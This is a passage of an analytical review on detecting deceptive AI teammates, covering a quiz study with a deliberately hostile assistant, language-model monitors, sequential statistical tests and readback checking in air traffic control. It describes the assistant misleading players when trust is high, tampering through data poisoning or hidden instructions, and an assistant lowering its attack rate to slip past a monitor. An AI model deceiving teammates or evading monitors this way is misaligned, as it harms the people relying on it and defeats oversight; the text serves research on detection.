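A trivia game gives immediate and unambiguous feedback, which most workplaces don't. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and some decisions never have a clear result. Musaffar and colleagues write that their method suits tasks with immediate feedback because it needs accurate information about who was right. They say in their ethics statement that this requirement makes the attack largely ineffective in real-world settings.

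But feedback also protected the players, who learned after every round whether the assistant had been wrong and could give it fewer points next time. Without that information, a team might trust a bad adviser for much longer, and the researchers suggest that slow feedback could make the harm worse. The experiment does not show which effect would be stronger, because every team got the answer immediately.

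The scoring rule also allowed players to hedge. They could leave 20 points with an adviser they doubted and lose only those 20, whereas a surgical team must either continue an operation or stop. In an all-or-nothing decision, a small amount of misplaced trust might change nothing or decide the outcome. University students playing a game also have less at stake than professionals, who usually have more experience of their colleagues and formal rules for checking each other's work. That experience might help them identify their most reliable colleague, which the students failed to do in 25 rounds.

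The researchers built the assistant to be hostile, so the experiment provides no evidence about how often an AI system would start to mislead its team without being designed to. It also does not cover the unintended errors that AI agents make in ordinary work. It is more relevant to an assistant that an outsider has tampered with. Musaffar and colleagues write in their later paper on detection that an outsider could do this by corrupting the data that a model learns from or by hiding instructions in the text it reads. An assistant built on a language model could also argue for its wrong answers, which might make it more persuasive but would give teammates and monitors more to check.

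### Why the evidence lies in the sequence

Any single wrong answer from the assistant in this game looks like an honest mistake, because the assistant had been wrong a quarter of the time even while it was helping, and a teammate had often made the same mistake. A monitor that judges one round at a time therefore has little evidence to use. When Musaffar and colleagues later tested language models on these recordings, the models without extra training flagged none when given one round at a time, but did better when given five or ten rounds together.

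Under the same assumption as before, a hostile assistant is wrong in 69 per cent of rounds and an honest one in 25 per cent, so a hostile assistant is 2.8 times as likely to give a wrong answer in any round. The table shows the probability, calculated with Bayes' rule, that the assistant is hostile given different records, first if one assistant in a hundred is hostile and then if half are.

| The assistant's record | If 1 in 100 is hostile | If 1 in 2 is hostile |
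|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 3% | 73% |
| Seven wrong out of ten | 47% | 99% |
| Ten wrong out of fifteen | 76% | More than 99% |

When hostile assistants are rare, the probability that an assistant is hostile is still close to 50% after seven wrong answers in ten, and by then two-thirds of the attack is over. The calculation also favors the monitor, because it assumes that the monitor has both error rates, is told after every round whether the assistant was wrong, and starts counting exactly when the attack begins. An assistant that was wrong less often would take longer to identify.

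Longer records may also reveal deception spread over several steps. In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated long interactions with language models and found "chains of deception" that tests of a single exchange could not detect.

A run of wrong answers shows that an assistant has become unreliable, but the cause could be a software fault rather than deliberate deception. The timing of the errors may help to distinguish the two. A faulty assistant should make mistakes regardless of how much the team trusts it or which teammates are wrong, while an assistant that chooses when to mislead should be wrong more often when a mistake will harm the team most. Detecting that difference takes more rounds than detecting the fall in accuracy. The quiz teams didn't need to know the cause to stop giving the assistant points, but an organisation would need to know it to decide whether to repair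 the assistant or look for an attacker.

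## Language models as monitors of other team members, 2025 to 2026

The quiz players stopped trusting the hostile assistant only after it had done much of its damage. A monitor might analyse the same record sooner and more systematically. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested language models, or simple programs that analyse their output, as monitors. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) studied an easier case, teams made up entirely of language models. The "rogue" agents in these teams were confused rather than hostile, but a single one could make the whole team fail.

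### Restarting a team before it fails

The main task was a detective game in which two agents look for a culprit among ten suspects. One agent has the culprit's description and the other has descriptions of all the suspects. The first can ask whether a suspect has, say, a green shirt, and can end the game at any turn by accusing someone. In another version, every agent can see all 20 suspects but has only a few facts about the culprit. The models struggled when the instructions mentioned suspects and accusations, so the researchers recast the culprit as a prize winner.

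The monitor looks for uncertainty just before an agent acts. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, so when it writes a suspect's number, the probabilities show how strongly it favours that suspect. One measure of uncertainty is entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

The entropy is 0.15 if an agent gives three suspects probabilities of 97, 2 and 1 per cent, and 1.09 if it gives them 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The monitor feeds measures of this kind and the turn number to a simple classifier, trained on 210 finished games, which estimates the team's chance of winning. If the estimate is too low, the monitor erases the conversation and restarts the game.

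The table shows the share of games that two-agent teams won. Each agent had its own monitor, which could restart the game once. The comparison with random restarts matters because any restart gives the team another chance to win.

| Model | No restarts | Random restarts | Monitored restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 55% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 63% | 68% |

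Allowing each monitor a second restart raised the average gain from 9 to 12 percentage points. The largest gain in the detective game was 17.4 points, with Llama, 14 suspects and two restarts. In the version where all agents have the same role, the gains were 4 to 7 points. With Qwen, random restarts also produced more than half of that gain.

Results on other tasks are weaker. In GovSim, a fishing simulation, agents share a stock of fish that collapses if they catch too much. Qwen-1.5-110B kept the stock from collapsing in seven of 20 games, and in 11 of 20 when the latest discussion could be restarted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published version adds code-writing tasks, where Barbi and colleagues found gains of at most 2.5 per cent.

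Restarts made the detective games 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on average. Some restarts were needless, since the researchers found nothing wrong in 24 per cent of the 50 cases they reviewed in which the monitor had triggered. In the other 76 per cent they found a fault, most often an agent passing on false information. The monitor also missed failures, with 20 per cent of games failing without triggering it.

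Such a crude monitor can still help because a needless restart does little harm in this game. Suppose a new game succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Restarting a game that would have failed gains 0.6 of a win on average, and restarting one that would have succeeded loses 0.4. If extra turns carry no penalty, restarting improves the chance of success whenever the current game has more than a 40 per cent chance of failing. That is the average failure rate, so the monitor only has to identify games that are going worse than usual.

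### When a correct warning still does harm

Few teams outside a game can start over, so a monitor usually has to interrupt work in progress. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show in *The Intervention Paradox* that such interruptions can do harm even when the monitor predicts failure well. They trained a small language model to predict whether a single agent would fail at its task. Given one failing and one successful attempt, the model ranked the failing one as riskier about 94 per cent of the time. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

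On a set of questions that require several searches, these interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64 per cent to between 34.7 and 38.5 per cent. The success rate of another, GLM-4.7, fell by 0 to 4 percentage points. Both agents had the same monitor, so the difference came largely from how well each coped with interruption.

Vasudev and colleagues describe the trade-off with three rates. The failure rate without a monitor is *p*, the share of failing attempts that intervention rescues is *r*, and the share of successful attempts that it ruins is *d*:

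change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

Intervention raises an agent's success rate only if its failure rate *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failures that intervention rescues and *d* is the share of successes it ruins. In a pilot study with simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89 per cent of the time, and intervention rescued about 12 per cent of failures and ruined about 56 per cent of successes. At those rates, intervention helps only when the agent fails more than 82 per cent of the time, and the predicted gain for this agent was nearly 5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the warnings raised success from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent. With the same values of *r* and *d*, intervention would have greatly reduced the success rate of an agent that usually succeeds, however good the predictions were.

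### Judging the quiz assistant from its record

In their March 2026 detection paper, Musaffar and colleagues gave language models only records of what the quiz teams and their assistant had said and done. They did this because a monitor cannot read everyone's probabilities in a team that includes people, and an assistant that misleads on purpose may show no uncertainty.

Each record covers one round of the trivia game and lists the difficulty of the question, the answer chosen by each player and by the assistant, the division of influence points, the correct answer and the players' chat. The model must classify the assistant as malicious or helpful. Its instructions include warnings that people may distrust a helpful assistant and that even an honest one will make more mistakes on harder questions. Some versions also include a description of a saboteur's tactics, and in some the model must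 write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

The researchers grouped the rounds into observation windows of three lengths. The ten-round set has 50 samples, two from each team. One is the team's ten helpful rounds, and the other is ten consecutive rounds chosen at random from its hostile phase. The five-round set has 100 samples. Both sets are half helpful and half hostile, so guessing would be right half the time. The one-round set contains all 625 rounds as separate samples.

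| Window | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | o3 | 82.0% accuracy |
| 10 rounds | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% accuracy |
| 10 rounds | GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% accuracy |
| 10 rounds | GPT-4o | 51.2% accuracy |
| 5 rounds | o3 | 82.4% accuracy |
| 5 rounds | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% accuracy |
| 5 rounds | GPT-4.1-mini, no written reasoning | 50.0% accuracy |
| 5 rounds | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | 82.6% accuracy |
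| 1 round | All models without fine-tuning | No flags at all |
| 1 round | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | 100% detection, 17.8% false positives |

The better models performed almost as well with a window of five rounds as with ten, which matters because the attack in this game lasts only 15 rounds. Xu and colleagues give the auditor in their simulations the longest possible window, the whole interaction, so that it can find inconsistencies between distant steps. Such an auditor cannot prevent the harm it finds, because the interaction is already over.

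Small differences in the table mean little. The paper gives narrow confidence intervals, such as 80.4 to 83.6 per cent for o3 on ten rounds, but these probably reflect repeated runs on the same samples. With only 50 samples, the uncertainty about new teams is closer to 10 points either way. The paper doesn't split the errors on longer windows into missed attacks and false accusations. If the errors were evenly divided and one assistant in a hundred were hostile, about 96 per cent of o3's accusations would be false.

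Fine-tuning on 50 samples made the smallest model competitive with o3. Per prompt, o3 took more than 3.5 times as long as GPT-4.1. For single rounds, the researchers trained the smallest model on three teams and tested it on the other 22. For five-round windows, they split the samples at random, so windows from the same team could appear in both training and testing, and the model may have recognised a team's style.

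In one experiment, Musaffar and colleagues removed the question difficulty and the influence points from the ten-round records. The accuracy of o3 fell, but the other models improved, and GPT-4o did significantly better than guessing for the first time. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that o3's reasoning had relied too much on secondary details. They removed both items together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. They also say they varied the description of a saboteur's tactics, but give no separate results for it.

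### Benign bias

Musaffar and colleagues call the models' tendency to classify the assistant as helpful "benign bias". It grew stronger as the window became shorter. With a five-round window, GPT-4.1-mini without written reasoning labelled every sample helpful, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. With a single-round window, every model without fine-tuning did the same, so none raised a false alarm or detected an attack.

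They connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with people even when they are wrong, and suggest it may extend to other machines. They also say the bias was worse in smaller models, but the ten-round results only partly fit this, because GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4.1-mini.

Work on written lies has found a similar tendency. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that four language models given simple instructions tended to call texts truthful. When asked to reason step by step, smaller models called more texts deceptive, but larger ones kept their bias towards truth under every kind of instruction. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reviews evidence that people also assume honesty until, for example, an inconsistency or a warning makes them suspicious, and that they detect lies no better than chance.

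But a monitor may label an assistant "helpful" after a single round without being biased. When hostile assistants are rare, one wrong answer is weak evidence of hostility, and "helpful" is still the best guess. The instructions included several reasons to excuse a mistake and did not state how common attacks were. A model could have raised its estimate of the chance of hostility after a wrong answer and still given the same verdict, because the format allowed only two. Asking for a probability would show whether a monitor had missed the warning sign or had detected it but treated it as too weak for an accusation. A later stage could also combine these probabilities across rounds.

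Fine-tuning changes this balance because attacks are common in the training data. Half of the samples in the training set for single rounds were malicious. A monitor trained this way would raise too many false alarms where attacks are rare.

### A rule that counts wrong answers

According to the paper's abstract, simple heuristics do not easily identify the hostile behaviour, but the paper reports no results for any heuristic. Its only baseline is random guessing. If the monitor has the correct answers, counting the assistant's mistakes would be an obvious alternative baseline.

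On single rounds, a rule that flags every wrong answer would catch every attack, because every attack was a wrong answer. It would also flag honest mistakes, which the assistant made in about a quarter of the 250 helpful rounds, or 62 of them. If the assistant answered correctly in the 115 late rounds in which it did not attack, the rule would wrongly flag 62 of 365 harmless rounds, a false positive rate of 17 per cent. The fine-tuned model's results are almost identical, with 100 per cent detection and 17.8 per cent false positives, so it may have learned little more than to check the assistant's answer against the correct one.

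Counting wrong answers might also beat the models on longer windows. Suppose an honest assistant is wrong in 25 per cent of rounds and a hostile one in 69 per cent, and that each round is independent. A rule that classifies an assistant as hostile if it gives at least five wrong answers in ten would be right about 93 per cent of the time, or about 86 per cent with a cutoff of three in five. The rule might do worse on the real recordings, because the assistant attacked more often towards the end of the game, so some windows would contain fewer attacks. The researchers could run this test on their data in minutes, and without it the 82 per cent accuracy is hard to interpret.

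A language model might add more where nobody knows the right answer. It could detect, for example, that the assistant tends to support whichever player is least sure. Testing this would require records without the correct answers.

### Three flags and a long task

Musaffar and colleagues count how many rounds are flagged and judge the assistant hostile once the count reaches a threshold. They tried thresholds from one to 15 and got the best accuracy, about 78 per cent, with three. Every assistant in the recordings eventually turned hostile, and the paper doesn't specify which cases the accuracy covers.

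The paper also doesn't report how often the rule would accuse an assistant that stayed helpful for the whole game. The false positive rate gives an estimate, if false flags are independent. With a rate *f*, the chance of at least three in *n* rounds is:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ − *nf*(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½*n*(*n* − 1)*f*²(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻²

For *f* = 0.178, a helpful assistant has about a 26 per cent chance of receiving at least three flags within ten rounds and an 85 per cent chance within 25. On average, it would receive its third flag in round 17. If false flags cluster in a few teams, fewer assistants would reach three in a full game.

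The real figures could be worse. If the model flags honest mistakes, almost all of its false flags occur in the helpful phase, and the false-flag rate there is about 25 per cent. A helpful assistant would then have a 47 per cent chance of being accused within ten rounds.

A better classifier or a higher threshold only delays false accusations, and a higher threshold also makes the monitor slower to catch a real attack. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a helpful assistant would almost certainly receive fewer than three flags in 25 rounds, but would have an 88 per cent chance of receiving at least three in 500. A monitor that accuses after a fixed number of flags can work in a game of known length, but in an open-ended task it will eventually accuse everyone.

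Repeating an ordinary statistical test has the same defect. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined monitors that look for changes in automated grading systems. When a standard test with a nominal 5 per cent error rate was repeated after every observation, it raised false alarms in 67 to 75 per cent of data streams in which nothing had changed. A test designed for repeated use did so in 3 per cent.

### Tests that allow for repeated checking

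A sequential test avoids this by letting harmless rounds count in the assistant's favour. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each round, it multiplies the score by the probability of that round's result if the assistant is hostile, divided by the probability if it is helpful. If a hostile assistant gets a flag with probability *r* and a helpful one with probability *f*, the multipliers are:

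- after a flag: *r* / *f*
- after no flag: (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*)

In the quiz, a hostile assistant attacked in 69 per cent of rounds. If the fine-tuned model flags all of those rounds and 17.8 per cent of the rest, *r* is about 0.75. Each flagged round then multiplies the score by 4.2, and each unflagged round multiplies it by 0.30. After two flagged rounds the score is about 18. An unflagged round then reduces it to 5.4, and another flagged round raises it to 23.

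The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the highest chance of a false accusation that the designer will accept. If *α* is 5 per cent, the threshold is 20. While the assistant is helpful, the expected score after each round is no higher than the score before it. Ville's inequality guarantees that such a score has at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching 20, however long the task lasts, so the monitor can check after every round without exceeding that limit. Statisticians call a score with this property an e-process, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) recommends tests of this kind for audits that may stop at any time.

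*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) states that the guarantee for this kind of test requires the chance of a false flag to be at most *f* in every round, whatever happened earlier. The rounds don't have to be independent. An average rate of 17.8 per cent is therefore not enough. If the model flags honest mistakes more often on hard questions, the designer has to set *f* to the rate for hard questions, which makes the test slower. The same paper averages the score over many possible values of *r*, because how often an attacker will strike is seldom known in advance.

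The test also takes longer to detect an attack if the assistant is helpful first, which also builds people's trust. The quiz assistant was helpful for ten rounds before it attacked. If the model flagged two of those rounds, the score would have dropped to about 0.001 by the time the attack began. It would then take seven flags in a row to reach 20, instead of three.

One remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that old good behaviour cannot hide a recent change. With the quiz figures, this version would catch a hostile assistant after an average of about four rounds, nearly the same as counting to three flags from the start of the attack. It would falsely accuse a helpful assistant about once in 90 rounds, compared with once in 17 for the count. This version loses the lifetime guarantee, so it will also produce false accusations in a long enough task, but the designer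 can choose how often.

### Learning a stopping rule from past runs

In practice, nobody knows *r* and *f* exactly, and many monitors produce a graded score instead of a flag. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses past runs to calibrate a sequential test for AI agents. A separate model rates each step of a task, and simple trained classifiers estimate how many times more likely the ratings so far are in failed runs than in successful ones. The method then chooses an alarm threshold that this ratio exceeded, at any point, in only a few of the successful runs set aside for calibration.

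The method detected 78 per cent of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31 per cent of successful ones on a set of multi-step questions, with a permitted false positive rate of 40 per cent. The uncalibrated ratings detected 84 per cent of failing runs but wrongly flagged 60 per cent of successful ones. A 40 per cent limit is far too loose for most teams, though the researchers also tested stricter limits.

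Calibrating a monitor with 95 per cent confidence that its false positive rate is no higher than 5 per cent requires at least 59 successful runs under Sadhuka and colleagues' formula. The quiz recordings contain no complete game with a helpful assistant, so nobody could calibrate a 25-round monitor on them.

A simpler rule may do as well as E-valuator when each rating is reliable. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that raises an alarm the first time a single safety rating falls below a calibrated threshold, and compares it with E-valuator on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, both methods detected about 80 per cent of errors in mathematical solutions by Mistral-7B at a permitted false positive rate of 20 per cent, and the simple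 rule raised its alarms slightly earlier.

The results differed for conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies. The simple rule detected 32 per cent of the harmful conversations and E-valuator detected 54 per cent, but the simple rule raised its alarms earlier, after about a quarter of the conversation compared with half for E-valuator. Schirmer and colleagues point out that the safety ratings were less informative for these conversations. Monitoring a misleading teammate is probably closer to this case, because a single answer gives little evidence and the monitor has to combine evidence from several.

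### What the quiz recordings cannot test

The helpful rounds came first in every recorded game, so a monitor that appeared to detect hostility could have been detecting the stage of the game. By round 15 the players know each other, their chat may have become shorter, and they have had time to discuss the assistant's record. A fine-tuned model could learn any of these signs of a late round. Testing the monitor on games in which the assistant stayed helpful throughout, or was hostile from the start, would show which of the two it detects.

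The correct answers listed in the prompt also weaken the detection paper's claim that the monitor needs no information about the task. One paragraph of the methods section describes each record as including the correct answer, but another states that the researchers withheld it.

The paper is also inconsistent in calling the single-round set highly skewed towards benign behaviour, since 15 of every 25 rounds come from the hostile phase and the assistant attacked in 260 of the 625 rounds (42 per cent). Musaffar and colleagues attribute the false positives to a mismatch between this test set and the training samples, 50 per cent of which were malicious. That difference is small, and the assistant's honest mistakes are a more likely cause.

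All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may need less evidence or less training. The researchers tested the monitor only on recordings, a limitation that a better model would not remove. In a live game, a warning would change how players divided their points, and it could change which attacks the assistant chose, since it based them on players' trust. Players might also dismiss a correct warning, as people did in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*.

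An assistant with information about the monitor could also attack less often. If it kept its flag rate at 30 per cent, compared with 17.8 per cent for a helpful assistant, even a sequential test designed for exactly that 30 per cent rate would need roughly 70 rounds to raise the alarm. The assistant would do less harm per round, however, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance* proves an upper bound on the number of extra flagged events an attacker can cause without triggering the alarm, which grows roughly with the square root of the task's length. The bound covers only events that the monitor can detect, so it does not limit misleading answers that are never flagged.

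## Readback checks by language models and the weighing of errors by consequence, 2026

One radio exchange usually contains everything a language model needs to check a readback, whereas the model can learn little about a teammate from one round of a quiz. Language models could fix two weaknesses of the earlier checkers. HAAWAII's developers had to write a new rule when controllers used a phrase the software didn't cover, but a language model may recognise unfamiliar wording without one. It can also explain its verdict. A controller who reads that the pilot repeated heading 330 as 30 can judge the alarm faster than one who sees only a warning light.

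In *SCOPE*, published in May 2026, researchers in Hong Kong and Beijing tested this approach on 1,140 exchanges based on Chinese air traffic radio. Each exchange belonged to one of five classes, and 48 per cent were correct readbacks. Handwritten matching rules put only 26 per cent of the exchanges in the right class, which is worse than a program that labelled every exchange a correct readback.

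Qwen3-14B, an open language model, did no better, scoring 48 per cent when it had no examples to follow. A program that always answered "correct readback" would get the same score and the same F1 score as the table reports for the model, so the model almost certainly did that. The quiz monitors had also given a single answer, calling every round helpful. With a detailed task description written by hand, the model scored 43 per cent.

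### From a proposed label to a correction

The full system gives the model more information. In one test exchange, a controller tells flight CHH 7566 to hold short of runway 30L and keep its spacing from the aircraft ahead. The pilot repeats both instructions, but the callsign in the transcript is only "CHH 75".

First, a small classifier converts the two transmissions into a list of 768 numbers and estimates a separate probability for each of four labels: correct, incorrect, incomplete and non-standard. "Non-standard" means the information is right but the wording or order is unusual. For CHH 7566, the classifier's initial label is "incomplete".

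The classifier can also answer "unknown". Researchers call a task that allows this answer open-set detection. The classifier gives it when the eighth closest of the 2,456 exchanges in its training data is more than about 0.76 away from the new one, with distance measured as one minus the cosine. An exchange that far away is probably not a readback. For example, when a controller asks a pilot to report a heading and the pilot answers "Heading 240", there is no instruction to repeat. A classifier with only the four readback labels would have to choose one of them and might raise a false alarm.

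Next, the system finds similar exchanges with known labels to show the model. It collects the training exchanges whose instructions are most like the new one, then picks four for each label. To avoid near-duplicates, it scores each candidate like this:

score = 0.3 × similarity to the new readback − 0.7 × similarity to the closest example already chosen

A candidate with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.29, while one with 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.04. The system therefore prefers the less similar candidate, which adds something new.

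Finally, Qwen3-14B receives the new exchange, the classifier's label and the examples, with notes on the purpose and values of each example transmission. It works out the purpose and values of the new transmissions, compares them and chooses a final label. The researchers train only the small classifier and use Qwen3-14B as it is.

The model changes the label for CHH 7566 from "incomplete" to "incorrect", which matches the researchers' label, and explains that part of the flight number is missing. The researchers suspect that speech recognition software cut the number short, so the pilot may have made no mistake.

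If the final label is an anomaly, the system also offers a correction. It takes the controller's instruction and moves the callsign to the end, where a pilot normally says it.

### What the 91 per cent measures

With four examples per label, the system chose the right label for 91.05 per cent of exchanges. The classifier alone reached 87.02 per cent, so the language model added 46 right answers out of 1,140. Without the classifier's label, the rest of the system scored 73.77 per cent.

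The model nevertheless helped where it was needed, raising accuracy on wrong readbacks from 72 to 91 per cent, or by about 50 cases. It slightly lowered the total number of correct classifications in the other classes. The classifier represents each sentence as 768 numbers, which barely change when one digit in the sentence does, so it often took wrong readbacks for correct ones. Latent semantic analysis had the same weakness. Choosing examples by shared characters worked better than several methods based on similar meaning.

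The data are semi-synthetic. The instructions and correct readbacks come from real radio traffic, transcribed by trained controllers, but the researchers made the anomalies by changing a value, removing a required item or altering the phrasing in correct readbacks. Since they made the training and test anomalies in the same way, the system may have learned patterns in the researchers' edits as well as how pilots speak. HAAWAII's learned detector had done far worse on real errors than on artificial ones.

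The paper also reports that the system corrected 488 of 505 anomalous readbacks (96.63 per cent). This is mainly a detection rate, because once the system has flagged an anomaly, it only has to rearrange an instruction it already has, without identifying the pilot's error. The 505 cases also don't quite match the test set. For instance, the correction table contains 284 incorrect readbacks, while the test set contains 268.

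The paper doesn't give a false positive rate, but its totals imply an upper limit. The system made 102 mistakes, about 24 of them on incorrect readbacks. If the other 78 were all correct readbacks with the wrong label, the false positive rate would be 14 per cent. The true figure could be well above or well below HAAWAII's 6.6 per cent on recorded speech. A separate table lists "recall" for high-risk instructions, such as 95.5 per cent for altitude changes, but in every row it equals the accuracy. This happens when recall is averaged over all the classes, including correct readbacks, so these figures don't show how many errors the system caught.

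The researchers asked two other language models to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. GPT-5.3 gave averages of 4.66 for accuracy and 4.24 for completeness, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave 4.81 and 3.87. No controllers rated the explanations, so the test doesn't show whether the explanations help someone respond to an alarm.

The faster check is less accurate. The researchers' average time of 3.17 seconds per exchange is for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which chose the right label 88.07 per cent of the time and gave only 12 more right answers than the classifier did on its own. They argue that the warning could still arrive in time, because a readback lasts one to three seconds and the aircraft takes another 4.7 seconds on average to respond. However, the check can't finish before the pilot has finished speaking. If it starts then, about 1.5 seconds remain for speech recognition, which the timing excludes,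 and for the controller to notice the warning and call the pilot. A later warning could still prevent harm, but the aircraft might already have begun to turn or climb.

The abstract overstates the size of the problem by linking "readback anomalies" to about 80 per cent of aviation incidents. The introduction attributes that figure to a NASA survey and gives it for miscommunication in general, of which readback errors are only one kind.

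### Forty controllers and a thousand readbacks

An accuracy figure also counts every wrong label equally, though some anomalies hardly matter. In one test exchange, the pilot answers a frequency change with the callsign, "goodbye" and "Chengdu 122.8". The correct label is "non-standard" because the callsign should come last. The controllers at Kennedy airport accepted "See ya", so they would probably not have wanted an alarm for this exchange.

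*Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, published in August 2026, proposes scores that weight errors by their possible consequences. The researchers asked 40 controllers, 30 in China and five each in Singapore and India, to rate how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret each kind of information. On a scale from 0 to 10, callsigns, altitudes and runways averaged about 8.8, headings 7.2, conditions 5.1, frequencies 3.9 and speeds 2.6. A condition says when or how an instruction applies, such as "after passing RIVER" (a point on the route).

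The researchers then constructed 1,000 readbacks, 100 in each of ten categories. Three categories contain correct readbacks, which are exact repetitions, readbacks with filler words and readbacks with numbers in an unusual format. The other seven contain errors. A wrong speed or frequency or a dropped condition counts as "high" risk, a wrong altitude or callsign as "critical", and two or more critical errors in one readback as "extreme". A language model must decide whether each readback is correct and choose one of four risk levels, with "correct" as the lowest.

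A dangerous downgrade is a verdict that rates an error as less serious than it is. The paper divides the number of downgrades by all 1,000 readbacks, although only the 700 wrong ones can be downgraded:

dangerous downgrade rate = readbacks rated below their true risk / all readbacks

Without examples, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, correctly judged whether a readback was right or wrong 79 per cent of the time, and Alibaba's qwen-plus did so 78 per cent of the time. But gpt-4o-mini rated 46 per cent of all readbacks too low, compared with 5 per cent for qwen-plus. The readbacks that gpt-4o-mini rated too low made up about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

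Neither verdict score is impressive, because a program that always answered "wrong" would score 70 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 70.6. A program that also called every error extreme would never make a dangerous downgrade, so the table adds a column for readbacks that a model rated too high. This column is what remains after subtracting the two before it, and would therefore also include any unusable answers.

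| Model | Right or wrong judged correctly | Risk level correct | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "wrong, extreme" | 70.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | 70.6% | 24.4% | 3.1% | 72.5% |
| gpt-4o-mini, no examples | 79.4% | 48.5% | 45.9% | 5.6% |
| qwen-plus, no examples | 77.8% | 53.0% | 4.9% | 42.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini, full prompt | 80.2% | 54.0% | 4.9% | 41.1% |
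| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, full prompt | 89.6% | 87.8% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 94.6% | 93.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

While gpt-4o-mini underestimated risk, qwen-plus exaggerated it nearly as often. If qwen-plus's verdicts agreed with its risk levels and all its answers were usable, at most 49 of its 222 wrong verdicts were missed errors, because it rated only 49 errors too low. At least 173 were therefore false alarms, about 58 per cent of the 300 correct readbacks. Jameel and Helmke put errors at 1 to 4 per cent of readbacks, and at that frequency more than nine in ten of qwen-plus's alarms would be false.

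By the same reasoning, gpt-4o-mini wrongly flagged at most 19 per cent of correct readbacks but missed at least 150 of the 700 errors. Its downgrades averaged little more than one level. The controller still gets an alarm if a model downgrades a critical error to "high", but gets none if it downgrades a "high" error, because the next level down is "correct".

A low downgrade rate is therefore good evidence only when the model doesn't also rate too many readbacks too high. The full prompt, which adds rules, definitions of the risk levels and examples, cut gpt-4o-mini's downgrades from 46 to 5 per cent. But it also raised the share of readbacks rated too high from about 6 to 41 per cent and hardly improved the verdicts, so its main effect was to push the risk ratings up. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved much more and made few mistakes in either direction.

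### Fine-tuning and missing conditions

Fine-tuning produced the best results. The researchers trained three small open models on 2,853 further readbacks, giving more weight to severe errors and to the parts of the answer that state the risk. The models chose the right risk level in 24 to 38 per cent of cases before training and in 91 to 94 per cent afterwards. Their verdicts were right 93 to 95 per cent of the time.

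The printed results for the fine-tuned Llama model can't all be right, because the 93.6 per cent of readbacks given the correct risk level and the 8.0 per cent rated too low add up to 101.6 per cent. The other two models' figures are consistent. In most of their remaining mistakes about risk, these models rated it too low, even though the training had given severe errors extra weight. Qwen3-4B, for example, rated 60 readbacks too low and about ten too high.

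If all of those ten were false alarms on correct readbacks, the false positive rate would be 3.3 per cent. At that rate, if one readback in a hundred were wrong, up to 78 per cent of alarms would be false. The training and test readbacks also came from the same ten categories, so the gains partly reflect practice with the researchers' classification. The paper warns against using the balanced test set to judge whether a model is ready for live traffic.

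Language models still had difficulty identifying dropped conditions. "Climb to FL350" and "climb to FL350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but a pilot who misses the condition may climb too early and into the path of another aircraft. Before fine-tuning, models had F1 scores of only 0.08 to 0.38 for identifying a dropped condition, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 for a wrong callsign, runway or other target. A model with a low score may still have flagged the readback but named the wrong type of error. The researchers write that dropped conditions were still hard after fine-tuning, partly because the training data contained few of them, but they give no separate scores for the fine-tuned models. HAAWAII's rules had also failed on a time restriction.

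The controllers disagreed about how serious a dropped condition is. Half rated it "high", the level the researchers adopted, while 45 per cent chose "critical" or "extreme". The severity probably depends on the condition, since forgetting to wait for a crossing aircraft is more dangerous than climbing a little early through empty airspace. A model that always rates a dropped condition "high" never makes a dangerous downgrade by the paper's definition, although nearly half the controllers would say it had underestimated the risk.

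### Linear and geometric scores

The paper contains another test, in which models extract the actions and values from 500 real instructions. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, took only this test. The researchers turned the controllers' ratings into weights, such as 1.0 for an altitude, 0.5 for a condition and 0.2 for the name of a control unit. They then calculated two scores for each action:

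linear score = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

geometric score = exp(Σ *w*ᵢ log(*ε* + *m*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of an item, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the model extracted it correctly and 0 if not. The constant *ε*, set at 0.00001, avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

If a model turns "descend flight level 240" into 250, the linear score is 0.68 and the geometric score is 0.02. If it confuses Singapore Ground with Singapore Tower, the scores are 0.92 and 0.39. The researchers prefer the geometric score because they don't want several minor successes to make up for one serious mistake.

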